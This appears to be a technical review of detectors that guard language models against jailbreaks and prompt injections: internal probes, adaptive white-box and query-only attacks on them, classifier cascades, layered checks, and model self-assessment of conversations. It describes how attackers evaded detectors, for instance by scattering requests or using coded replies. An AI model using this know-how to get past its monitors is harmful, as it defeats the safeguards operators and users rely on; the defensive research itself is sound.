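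The definition of an error also differs. Tramèr counts it as an error when the detector rejects an unaltered input, but an operator loses nothing if a detector flags a plain request for bomb-making instructions. A detector that flagged all such requests would be useful, but Tramèr's proof could not be used to build a robust classifier for those requests from it.

The theorem therefore sets no limit on detectors for prompts, but it supports doubting claims that a small probe catches every wording of a harmful request. Those claims need strong evidence, because training a model to refuse such requests in every wording has proved very difficult.

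### Attackers who can inspect the detector

An attacker with full access made Free Jailbreak Detection no better than guessing on Vicuna-7B. Several detectors that read hidden states or gradients have done as badly. The Manifold Trajectory Kinetics paper gave attackers the weights, the gradients and the detector, and set each detector's threshold for a false-positive rate of about 5%. The table compares the share of attacks caught before and after the attackers adapted to the detector. It also gives the share of adaptive attacks that produced a harmful reply, whether or not the detector flagged them.

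| Detector | Standard attacks caught, Llama-2-7B | Adaptive attacks caught, Llama-2-7B | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B | Adaptive attacks caught, Vicuna-7B | Harmful replies, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 81% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 57% | 0% | 81% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 67% | 0% | 90% |
| Neighbour ranks | 95% | 76% | 72% | 85% | 88% |

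On Vicuna-7B, the first four detectors caught no attacks. On Llama-2-7B, HSF caught 28%, the most of the four, but it had started at only 38%. Changing the threshold of a detector that misses every attack would not fix it without also making it flag many more harmless prompts.

The neighbour-rank detector did much better, though its own developers ran the test. It sorts stored prompts by distance, and sorting has no useful gradient, so the attackers had to optimise stand-ins for the real score. This makes an attack harder to design, but it may also make the test too easy for the detector to pass. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke several image defences that had seemed strong mainly because attackers could not get useful gradients from them.

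The sample may also have been small. The paper gives the test set as 500 attacks, but for the kind of attack it describes as strongest, all nine detection rates it reports on Llama-2-7B match a whole number of attacks out of 21. If the 76% represents 16 attacks out of 21, the true rate could be from about 55% to 89%. The neighbour-rank detector is still clearly ahead of the other four, but how well it would withstand a better attack is unknown.

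#### JBShield and its replacement

The detector JBShield gives each prompt one score for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak. It flags the prompt only if both scores are high, so an attacker has to keep only one of them low. Its developers reported that an adaptive attack never succeeded against it on Llama-3-8B. According to Derya and Sunar, the developers neither described the attack in detail nor released code for it.

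Derya and Sunar, who had no part in building JBShield, attacked it in five main tests on Llama-3-8B. On average, 46% of their attacks drew a harmful reply without being flagged, and the highest figure was 53%. When they recalibrated JBShield with a different number of examples, one version let through 64%. These percentages leave out prompts for which the search never produced a finished attack. Counting those prompts as failed attacks lowers the average for the main tests to about 43%.

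They then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification. It measures how closely the hidden states match a refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. The detector calculates the Mahalanobis distance from these numbers to two groups of known prompts, one harmless and one plainly harmful, and uses the smaller distance as its score:

score = min( distance to harmless group, distance to harmful group )

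A high score means the prompt resembles neither group. Plain harmful requests usually pass the detector, so the model has to refuse them itself. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, the detector caught all 164 attacks that Derya and Sunar had developed against JBShield. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 81%.

Those attacks were not aimed at the new detector. When Derya and Sunar attacked it knowing exactly how it works, 7 of 100 attempts succeeded, which is consistent with a true rate between about 3% and 14%. The attempts averaged 515 steps, 13 times as many as the attacks on JBShield. Much of that increase comes from failed attempts that ran to the 600-step limit. Successful attempts averaged 181 steps, less than five times the average for JBShield.

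Derya and Sunar attribute the low success rate to a conflict between the attacker's aims: the changes that make the model comply also make the prompt look unusual. They suggest that this conflict happened to be weak for the seven requests where the attack succeeded. That is plausible, but they tried only two attack designs on one model, and a better design might achieve both aims more often.

The detector did worse than the 7% against PAIR, catching only 58% of its fluent, model-written jailbreaks, even though PAIR isn't designed to evade the detector. It caught 72% of AutoDAN's. An attacker who knows the detector can choose the existing attack it handles worst, so an adaptive test should include the strongest standard attacks as well as newly optimised ones.

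#### A probe for injected instructions

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on Qwen3-4B. The model played a customer-service assistant, and the attacks were mostly direct attempts by the user to override its instructions. Before any adaptive attack, the probe distinguished attacks from harmless questions with similar vocabulary with an AUROC of 0.993. A separate text classifier scored 0.709.

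At a false-positive rate of 5%, a white-box attack on the probe cut its detection rate from 100% to 48%. The text classifier's rate fell only from 63% to 60%, leaving it ahead of the probe. An attack designed for one detector may therefore leave another almost unaffected. The comparison doesn't show that the text classifier is more robust, because the attack wasn't aimed at it.

The attack on the probe may have been weak. It added the same text to every prompt, whereas an attacker could tailor the text to each request. In a separate experiment, Wen and colleagues optimised added text solely to make the model obey, and the share of attacks the model obeyed fell from 28% to 10%. An optimiser that makes attacks less effective is unlikely to find the text that best evades a detector. Wen and colleagues recommend using the probe only alongside other defences.

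### Attackers without the weights

Companies with closed models can object that white-box tests are unrealistic, because outsiders have neither the weights nor the hidden states. The objection has some merit. All the attacks above that were optimised against a particular detector used information from inside the model. An attacker without that information has to learn from the system's responses, as PAIR does, and the operator can slow this down by limiting queries or suspending accounts that trigger many flags.

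Keeping the detector secret protects fewer services than one might expect. If a service uses an open-weight model, anyone can download it, so only the probe and its threshold remain secret, and an attacker can train a similar probe on public data. The same is true when a team rents a closed model but runs its detector on the hidden states of a small open one. Employees or thieves may also gain access to a closed model's weights.

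Attackers can find a probe's weaknesses without gradients or knowledge of the model's design. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) used an ordinary language model to write test texts and improve them with feedback from a probe. The probe was meant to recognise high-stakes conversations, not manipulated prompts. The method found styles of writing that the probe regularly misjudged, including legal language that caused false alarms. Some weaknesses remained even when the texts had to fit a prescribed scenario.

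The email contest is the best evidence on injections. It ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025 and drew about 460,000 submissions. Participants received public descriptions of the defences, but for each submission they saw only which stages had succeeded, such as whether the email had escaped detection and whether the assistant had tried to send a message, and not the assistant's reply.

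One defence was TaskTracker, the probe that compares a model's hidden states before and after the model processes outside text. It read the hidden states of open models from the Phi family, while the assistant was either Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini. When the assistant was GPT-4o-mini, an attacker had to control it while also avoiding detection in a different model's hidden states.

The table compares TaskTracker with a commercial text classifier and a language model instructed to act as a judge. The first column covers only the scenario in which GPT-4o-mini had to reveal a figure from another email. The second averages over all scenarios and includes only teams that eventually succeeded. For the third, the organisers reran the detectors on 25,323 first-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool. Ranges cover different versions of the same detector.

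| Detector | Teams that beat it | Average tries before first success | Attacks caught when rerun | Real harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60–68% | 0% |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76–95% | 4.0–5.7% |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 | 99% | 5.0% |

TaskTracker was harder to beat than the text classifier, but 44% of the teams that tried succeeded without seeing its scores. The average of 159 tries overstates what a typical successful team needed, since the standard deviation of 519 suggests that a few teams made a very large number of attempts. A program could make 159 attempts quickly if nothing limited its queries.

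Part of TaskTracker's lead over the text classifier may come from a looser threshold. On 1,000 legitimate Enron emails, the text classifier flagged none, while the two versions of TaskTracker that the organisers tested flagged 40 and 57. An email assistant that flagged one legitimate message in 20 would annoy most users. A fairer comparison would set each detector's threshold to give the same false-positive rate.

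The rerun results look better than the contest results because the attackers could no longer adapt. TaskTracker with Phi-3.5 caught 95% of the recorded first-phase attacks and 99% of the 3,688 from the second phase. Attackers had written many of those emails to beat a different defence. A builder can use the recorded attacks as a demanding standard test, but they can't replace a new contest against the builder's own detector.

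The contest was in some ways easier for attackers than real life and in other ways harder. Abdelnabi and colleagues did not penalize failed attempts and reported progress at every stage, while someone who plants an instruction in a stranger's inbox may never learn what happened to it. But participants had only weeks or months, and criminals can keep trying for as long as an attack might make money. Human testers have also spent about 1,700 hours attacking a deployed system that contains a probe, but that system has other checks as well.

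Keeping the weights and the detector secret makes attacks slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent them. An operator with a closed model can reasonably estimate its current risk with query-only tests, but it should also use white-box tests to find out how much of its security depends on secrecy.

### Judging a detector that has survived

No internal detector covered here has survived a strong white-box test by independent researchers. The table shows the limited evidence for the two that held up best.

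| Detector | Result with full knowledge of the detector | Who tested it | Effort | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour ranks | 76% and 85% of attacks caught | Its developers | 1,000 steps | Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, from 2023 |
| Representation Trajectory Verification | 7% of attempts succeeded | Its developers | Up to 600 steps | Llama-3-8B, from 2024 |

Developers know their own defence well, which can help them attack it, but they have little incentive to keep attacking once the results look good. No attacks on JBShield succeeded in its developers' test, but 46% succeeded in a test by outsiders. Developers can also make mistakes. In November 2026 Mitra added a note to the paper on harmless reference regions, stating that errors in the evaluation code left its experimental results unsupported. Those results included tests of a probe that reads the start of the model's reply, so the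 tests aren't evidence for or against such probes.

The age and size of the model matter because a detector's signal depends on how the model processes harmful requests. The results for both detectors in the table come only from small models that do not write out long reasoning before they answer. Wen and colleagues found that when Qwen3-4B reasoned at length first, the point at which they could reverse its decision to obey an attack was much less distinct. A detector that reads only the end of the prompt may therefore work less well on such a model, and its resistance to attack may not carry over.

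Builders who test their own detector should first check that the attack works. With the detector switched off, the attack should succeed about as often as the best known attacks on the same model. It should also beat an older detector that other researchers have already broken. If it fails either check, a good result for the new detector probably reflects a weak attack.

The tester should then increase the attacker's effort until the share of attempts that succeed without being flagged stops rising. Reporting this share at 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 search steps is much more informative than reporting it at a single limit. The detector's threshold has to stay fixed throughout, at a false-positive rate the service could accept, and the share has to be calculated over all attempts, including those where the search found nothing.

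People who did not build the detector should try to defeat it. They should have full access to the detector, its threshold and its code, and be paid for each success. A company that can't publish its weights can give outside testers supervised access. A separate test in which attackers can only send queries, with the same limits and feedback as in the real service, shows how much protection secrecy adds.

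## Combining the detector with other checks in service

A detector that makes too many mistakes to refuse prompts by itself can still pick out the few to send to a check that uses more compute. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. Anthropic and Google have both tested cascades that begin with a probe, and these use far less compute than having a language model check every prompt.

### What can follow a flag

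The system does not have to refuse a prompt that the detector flags. The possible responses differ in how much they inconvenience a harmless user and how much they reveal to an attacker.

| Response | Effect on a harmless user | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the prompt | Loses the answer | That this wording fails |
| Send it to another check | Usually a short delay at most | Only the final decision |
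| Answer with extra instructions or a weaker model | Gets a more limited answer | Depends on whether the service announces it |
| Record it for later review | Nothing at the time, but staff may read the conversation | Nothing until the service acts |

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* gives an example of the third response. If a classifier flags a possible request for spam or malware, the system can add instructions to the system prompt, the background text that guides the model's behavior.

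According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Claude Fable 5 without safeguards would be as good at hacking as Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026. Fable 5 therefore passed flagged cybersecurity and biology requests to the older, weaker Opus 4.8 and told the user. Another safeguard secretly worsened answers for people suspected of building competing models. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that Anthropic then promised to make this safeguard visible too, and expected more false positives as a result. A hidden safeguard gives attackers little to learn from, but harmless users who get a poor answer can't tell that a filter caused it.

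Prompt injections need different handling because the user is the victim. If a detector flags a web page, the system can drop that page and continue with the task, or ask the user to confirm before the agent sends a message or makes a payment.

### Why the first check can be looser

Suppose the first check catches a share d₁ of attacks and flags a share f₁ of harmless prompts. Of the prompts it passes on, the second check flags a share d₂ of the attacks and f₂ of the harmless ones. If the system refuses only what both checks flag, then

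detection rate = d₁ × d₂

false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

A detector that catches only half of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.05% might catch 95% of them at a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts. It can then serve as a first check that passes the prompts it flags to a second check. If the second check flags 1% of the harmless prompts it receives and 95% of the attacks, the two checks together catch 90% of attacks at an overall false-positive rate of 0.05%.

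The second check's task is harder than the 1% suggests, because the harmless prompts it receives are the ones the first check rated most suspicious. A team should therefore measure f₂ and d₂ on prompts that the first check forwards, not on ordinary traffic. The second check can't catch attacks that the first one misses, so the first threshold has to be loose enough to forward nearly all attacks.

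### What a cascade costs

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, on the probe's score s:

- if s ≤ τ₁, accept the prompt
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, let the second check decide
- if s ≥ τ₂, flag the prompt

If the probe costs c₁ per prompt, the second check costs c₂, and a share q of prompts falls between the thresholds, then

average cost = c₁ + q × c₂

If the second check takes 1 unit of compute, an all-layer probe takes about 0.00005 units, going by the operation counts for Gemma 3 27B. If the probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the second check, the average compute per prompt is 0.00005 + 0.055 × 1, or about 0.055 units, which is one-eighteenth of what running the second check on everything would take. The second check accounts for nearly all of this, so sending it half as many prompts would halve the total, while reducing the probe's own compute would save almost nothing.

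The saving is much smaller if the first check is itself a language model. In a cascade built by Cunningham and colleagues, the first model used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. By the same formula, the cascade uses an average of 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433 units of compute, 77% of it in the first model. Replacing that model with a probe that passes on 5.5% of traffic cuts compute by a factor of 7.9, which matches the roughly eightfold reduction they report.

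### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues' final system, published in January 2026 as Constitutional Classifiers++, uses such a probe. Like their earlier probe, it targets only weapons of mass destruction, so its results don't cover jailbreaks on other subjects or prompt injections.

The older system, from Sharma and colleagues, used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Attackers beat it by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, or by getting the model to reply in coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt. These disguises also made the model less capable. In a test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

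Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which checks the reply together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Unlike a detector that reads only the prompt, it can catch a scattered request when the model starts to put the pieces together.

In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange. If the score crosses a threshold, an exchange classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gives a second score, and the system combines the two:

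final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system stops any reply with a final score above 0, and the probe's score is 3. If the classifier's score is −2, the final score is 0.75 and the system stops the reply. If the classifier is much more confident that the exchange is harmless and its score is −5, the final score is −0.6 and the reply continues. This cascade has no upper threshold above which the probe alone can stop a reply. Sending the 0.05% of traffic that the system flags straight to refusal would avoid only about 1% of the second-stage checks.

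Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic during December 2025 as a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored exchanges without affecting what users received. Out of every million exchanges, the probe sent about 55,000 (5.5%) to a second check, and the full system flagged 500 (0.05%). The team doesn't report how many flags were correct, so we know only that false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic.

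The table compares this system with its predecessors. The amount of computing is relative to the older system. A high-risk finding is a jailbreak that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost | Attempts by human testers | High-risk findings | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
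| One exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 28 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude, compared with the 23% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original classifiers.

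Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, with rewards of up to $35,000. The only high-risk finding took 30 hours, and nobody found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. This is good evidence that the system is hard to beat, but it doesn't show that the older ones were easier. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four findings on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The campaigns also used different models and partly different questions. Experts outside the reward programme did find jailbreaks that worked across the questions for the cascade of two language models, though this took automated tools and a lot of effort.

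#### Two refusal rates for the older system

Cunningham and colleagues give two refusal rates for the older design, 0.38% and 0.073%. The first is the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured. The second is from the first week in service of a version that Cunningham and colleagues built themselves, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

The final system cut refusals by 87% from the 0.38% baseline, but only by about a third from the 0.073% baseline, and it refused more often than the cascade of two language models. The 0.073% baseline is better because the same team built and measured all four systems, although the traffic came from different periods. The final system's main improvement was therefore that it needed less computation.

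#### Why the two scores work better together

On the recorded jailbreak attempts used to test the earlier probe, averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. Averaging two language-model classifiers helped less. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the difference to the probe and the Haiku-based classifier making less similar errors. Those two ranked the attempts less similarly than the two language models did, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. They chose the averaging weights on the test data, which could inflate the result, but equal weights worked almost as well.

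The second classifier should also reduce false alarms on scientific requests, because the probe alone flagged more harmless ones than the Haiku-based classifier did. The study gives no figures for the combined system on such requests, so a service with many chemists or biologists among its users would have to measure this itself.

### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade that detects cyber misuse from prompts alone. When the probe is uncertain, a larger model makes the decision.

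On the weighted error measure, the chosen probe scored 2.64%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.04% and the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21%. The best cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, presumably because Flash's answer replaced the probe's in cases where the probe was right. Pairing the probe with Flash also worked better than pairing it with Pro at every level of spending, even though the cost estimates for Pro left out its reasoning tokens.

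Kramár and colleagues also state that a cascade can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. This probably refers to a setting that sends Flash fewer than 8% of prompts, because checking 8% of prompts of average length would cost about one-twelfth as much as checking them all. The confidence intervals of most settings overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The researchers state that their methods do little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

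### Whether different checks fail on different inputs

Adding checks helps most if they miss different attacks. If two checks miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same prompts, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then both miss

p₁p₂ + ρ √[ p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ]

If the detector and a second check each miss 10% of manipulated prompts, together they miss 1% when their misses are independent, 6.6% when the correlation between their misses is 0.62, and 10% when it is 1. Security guides often recommend combining checks on the assumption that this correlation is low.

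Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested that assumption with seven checks on the older open model Vicuna-7B:

- a likelihood filter
- a count of unusual tokens
- a separate guard model with 8 billion parameters
- a probe on a middle layer
- a probe on an early layer
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- a method that alters copies of the prompt and takes a vote on the replies

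Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the filter, the token count and the probes to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. They then attacked each check separately on 100 harmful requests, using an automated search for fluent jailbreaks that used information about how the check worked. They ran every search three times.

They recorded which requests the attack got past each check, then calculated the correlation for each pair of checks. As a baseline, they also calculated the correlation between separate runs of the same attack on the model with no protection. It was 0.62, even though there were no checks to share a weakness, because some requests are easier to get answered than others.

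Among the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Only five pairs exceeded the baseline of 0.62, by at most 0.026. That is less than the uncertainty in the baseline itself, since the three estimates behind it differed by up to 0.094. Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that adjusting for how easily the unprotected model answered each request removed 71% of the average correlation. The study therefore found no pair with a clear shared weakness, but it doesn't support assuming that misses are independent either.

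#### The two probes

A correlation between two checks means little when one of them has stopped working, as the probes show. The middle-layer probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93 and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests, but it blocked none of the 300 prompts optimised against it. The early-layer probe was better at telling two harmless datasets apart (AUROC 0.87) than at telling harmful from harmless prompts (0.64), so it had mostly learned to recognise topics or sources.

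Alotaibi and Ahmed also collected the 800 final prompts from all the searches for one run and tested every check on them. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none, so their failures overlapped completely. The middle-layer probe blocked 30 and the guard model blocked 786.

A high block rate can also be misleading, because the blocked attacks might have failed anyway. On Llama-2-7B, the middle-layer probe blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts, but the unprotected model had given a harmful answer to only one of those 48. Running the same prompts through the unprotected model takes little compute and shows whether a check is stopping attacks that would have worked.

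#### Attacking the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked combinations of checks directly. The table compares the results with the prediction that an attack would succeed on a request if it had beaten every check separately on that request.

| Combination | Predicted attack success | Actual attack success | Success against the best single check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven checks | 2% | 2% | 3% |
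| Six checks, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token count and altered copies | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The prediction was too optimistic for every combination except the full stack, where the guard model stopped nearly every attack and too few succeeded to show a clear difference. No pair did better than its better member alone. On Llama-2-7B, attacks on the six checks succeeded 6% of the time, compared with a predicted 1%.

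False refusals were a worse problem. Of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, the checks led to refusals of 60 when run separately, but the combined stack refused 83, including 23 that no check had refused alone. It also refused 398 of a sample of 400 prompts from OR-Bench. Two of the checks change the model's input, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

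These figures are strong evidence against adding weak checks. The guard model alone let 3% of attacks through and refused 26% of the harmless prompts, including some the model would have refused anyway. Adding the other six checks lowered attack success by less than one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance, and raised false refusals to 83%.

The guard model was less dependable than these results suggest. When another language model rewrote the harmful requests, 19% of attacks got past the guard, compared with 22% without protection. This attack used only 24 candidate prompts per request, while the first used 720. The attacks on the guard started from prompts already tried on the unprotected model, which may have made the guard look slightly worse than it was. Even so, a team that tested only the first attack would have badly overestimated the guard, which was its best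 check.

These results come from two models with 7 billion parameters, tested only on single-prompt attacks. Grading was also uncertain, since the automated grader and a human reader often disagreed on difficult replies. Replacing the automated grades with human labels where they existed still left every pair of checks that excluded the guard no higher than the baseline, so the finding about correlations didn't depend on the automated grader.

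#### Why Anthropic's result can also hold

Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and classifier make different errors. They compared how classifiers ranked the same recorded attacks, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a new attack on each check and compared which requests got through. The two findings are compatible because two checks can rank a fixed set of attacks differently and still both fail on the easiest requests once an attacker adapts to them.

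Anthropic's probe agreed with the Haiku-based classifier less than another language model did, but the probe and the classifier could still share many errors. In Wen and colleagues' test, an attack aimed at their probe hardly affected a separate text classifier, which also suggests that the two kinds of check can fail on different prompts. Neither result shows what would happen if an attacker optimised against both checks at once.

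The quality of the checks also matters. Anthropic's probe missed few of the recorded attacks, so it had useful information to add, while the probes on Vicuna contributed nothing under attack. The systems also combine their checks differently. Anthropic's averages two scores and applies one threshold to the result, so a confident second score can cancel a false alarm. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, any check could block a prompt, so a new check could only add refusals. A builder with two good detectors should therefore try averaging their scores, set the threshold on the average, and test the finished system by attacking it.

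### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

Anthropic also has Claude assess its own conversations, which requires neither a probe nor a separate classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes prompting this assessment with a short hidden instruction added after each of Claude's replies. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. Because the model has already processed the conversation, it only has to process the instruction and write a few more tokens.

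On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they don't count harm that both systems missed.

A false-positive rate of 1% is too high for refusing prompts, but it can be acceptable for finding accounts to review. If false alarms were independent, a harmless account with 50 conversations a day would get five or more flags on about one day in 7,000. An account with ten harmful conversations a day would get about eight flags a day. In practice false alarms are not independent, because someone who works in security or toxicology may trigger them repeatedly. A person therefore still has to read the conversations before the service acts.

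According to a press report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), self-assessment adds less than 2% to computing costs. Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night so that staff can review the worst cases. It found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer this way, and reported them to the US centre for missing and exploited children. When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes the weak result to feedback, since a blocked attacker can keep changing the prompt until it passes. Attackers don't see the flags when self-assessment runs offline.

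A jailbreak that gets the model to answer may also lead it to judge the conversation harmless. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, raises this objection and recommends keeping separate checks that the model's own reasoning can't override. The 54% success rate is consistent with the objection but doesn't prove it, because feedback may explain part of the figure. A probe isn't fully independent either, since it reads the same model's hidden states, but it doesn't rely on the model to report the problem.

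The probe cascade can stop a harmful reply before the model finishes it, but only for the kinds of harm in its training data. Self-assessment comes too late to stop the reply, but it can find kinds of misuse that nobody has built a classifier for. According to 凤凰网, it still caught 80% to 90% or more of fraud cases after the team had removed all fraud examples from its training data. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

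### A theoretical limit on separate filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering harmful content without access to the model's internals can be computationally infeasible, whether the filter checks prompts or replies. This suggests that filters outside the model cannot be enough.

The prompt result depends on the model having more computing power than the filter. Suppose someone hides a harmful request in a puzzle that takes a billion steps to solve. A model that can do that much work can recover the request, but a filter limited to a million steps can't distinguish that puzzle from one that hides a harmless request. Making the filter as powerful as the model would close this gap, but the main reason for using a smaller filter is that it takes less compute.

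The proof shows that such cases can exist, not that they are common or that every filter fails on today's models. The coded attacks on the older Constitutional Classifiers are a much weaker practical version of the same problem, and they reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on science questions by a third or more. If future models can follow disguised requests without losing as much ability, filters that use little compute and read only text will probably become less effective.

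This argument doesn't apply to a detector that reads the model's hidden states, because the detector can use the results of the model's computation. If the model decodes a hidden request while processing the prompt, the hidden states may contain a trace of it. If it decodes the request only while writing its answer, the detector has to keep reading the hidden states during the reply, as Anthropic's probe does. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe will find the trace in either case, and attackers have beaten many such detectors.

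### When a check doesn't run

Even a good detector doesn't protect traffic that never reaches it. Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that bugs in the surrounding software could be as effective as jailbreaks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a much larger gap, which Anthropic disclosed in 2026. The chats were on platforms where contractors rate the model's answers, which the company's February risk report had not considered. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the chats were short. But it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and said other gaps like this one were now more likely.

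An operator can look for such gaps by regularly sending known test prompts through every product, programming interface and internal tool that uses the model, and checking that the expected flags appear. The operator should also monitor how much traffic each check receives, since a broken connection can look like a drop in attacks.

The operator also has to decide what happens if the second check goes down while the probe still works. In Anthropic's trial, refusing everything the probe flagged would have raised refusals from 0.05% to 5.5% of traffic, while accepting it all would have removed the protection. A better fallback is to switch to a threshold, chosen in advance, at which the probe alone refuses about as much traffic as the whole cascade normally does. The probe alone would miss more attacks than the cascade, so this fallback suits only short outages.
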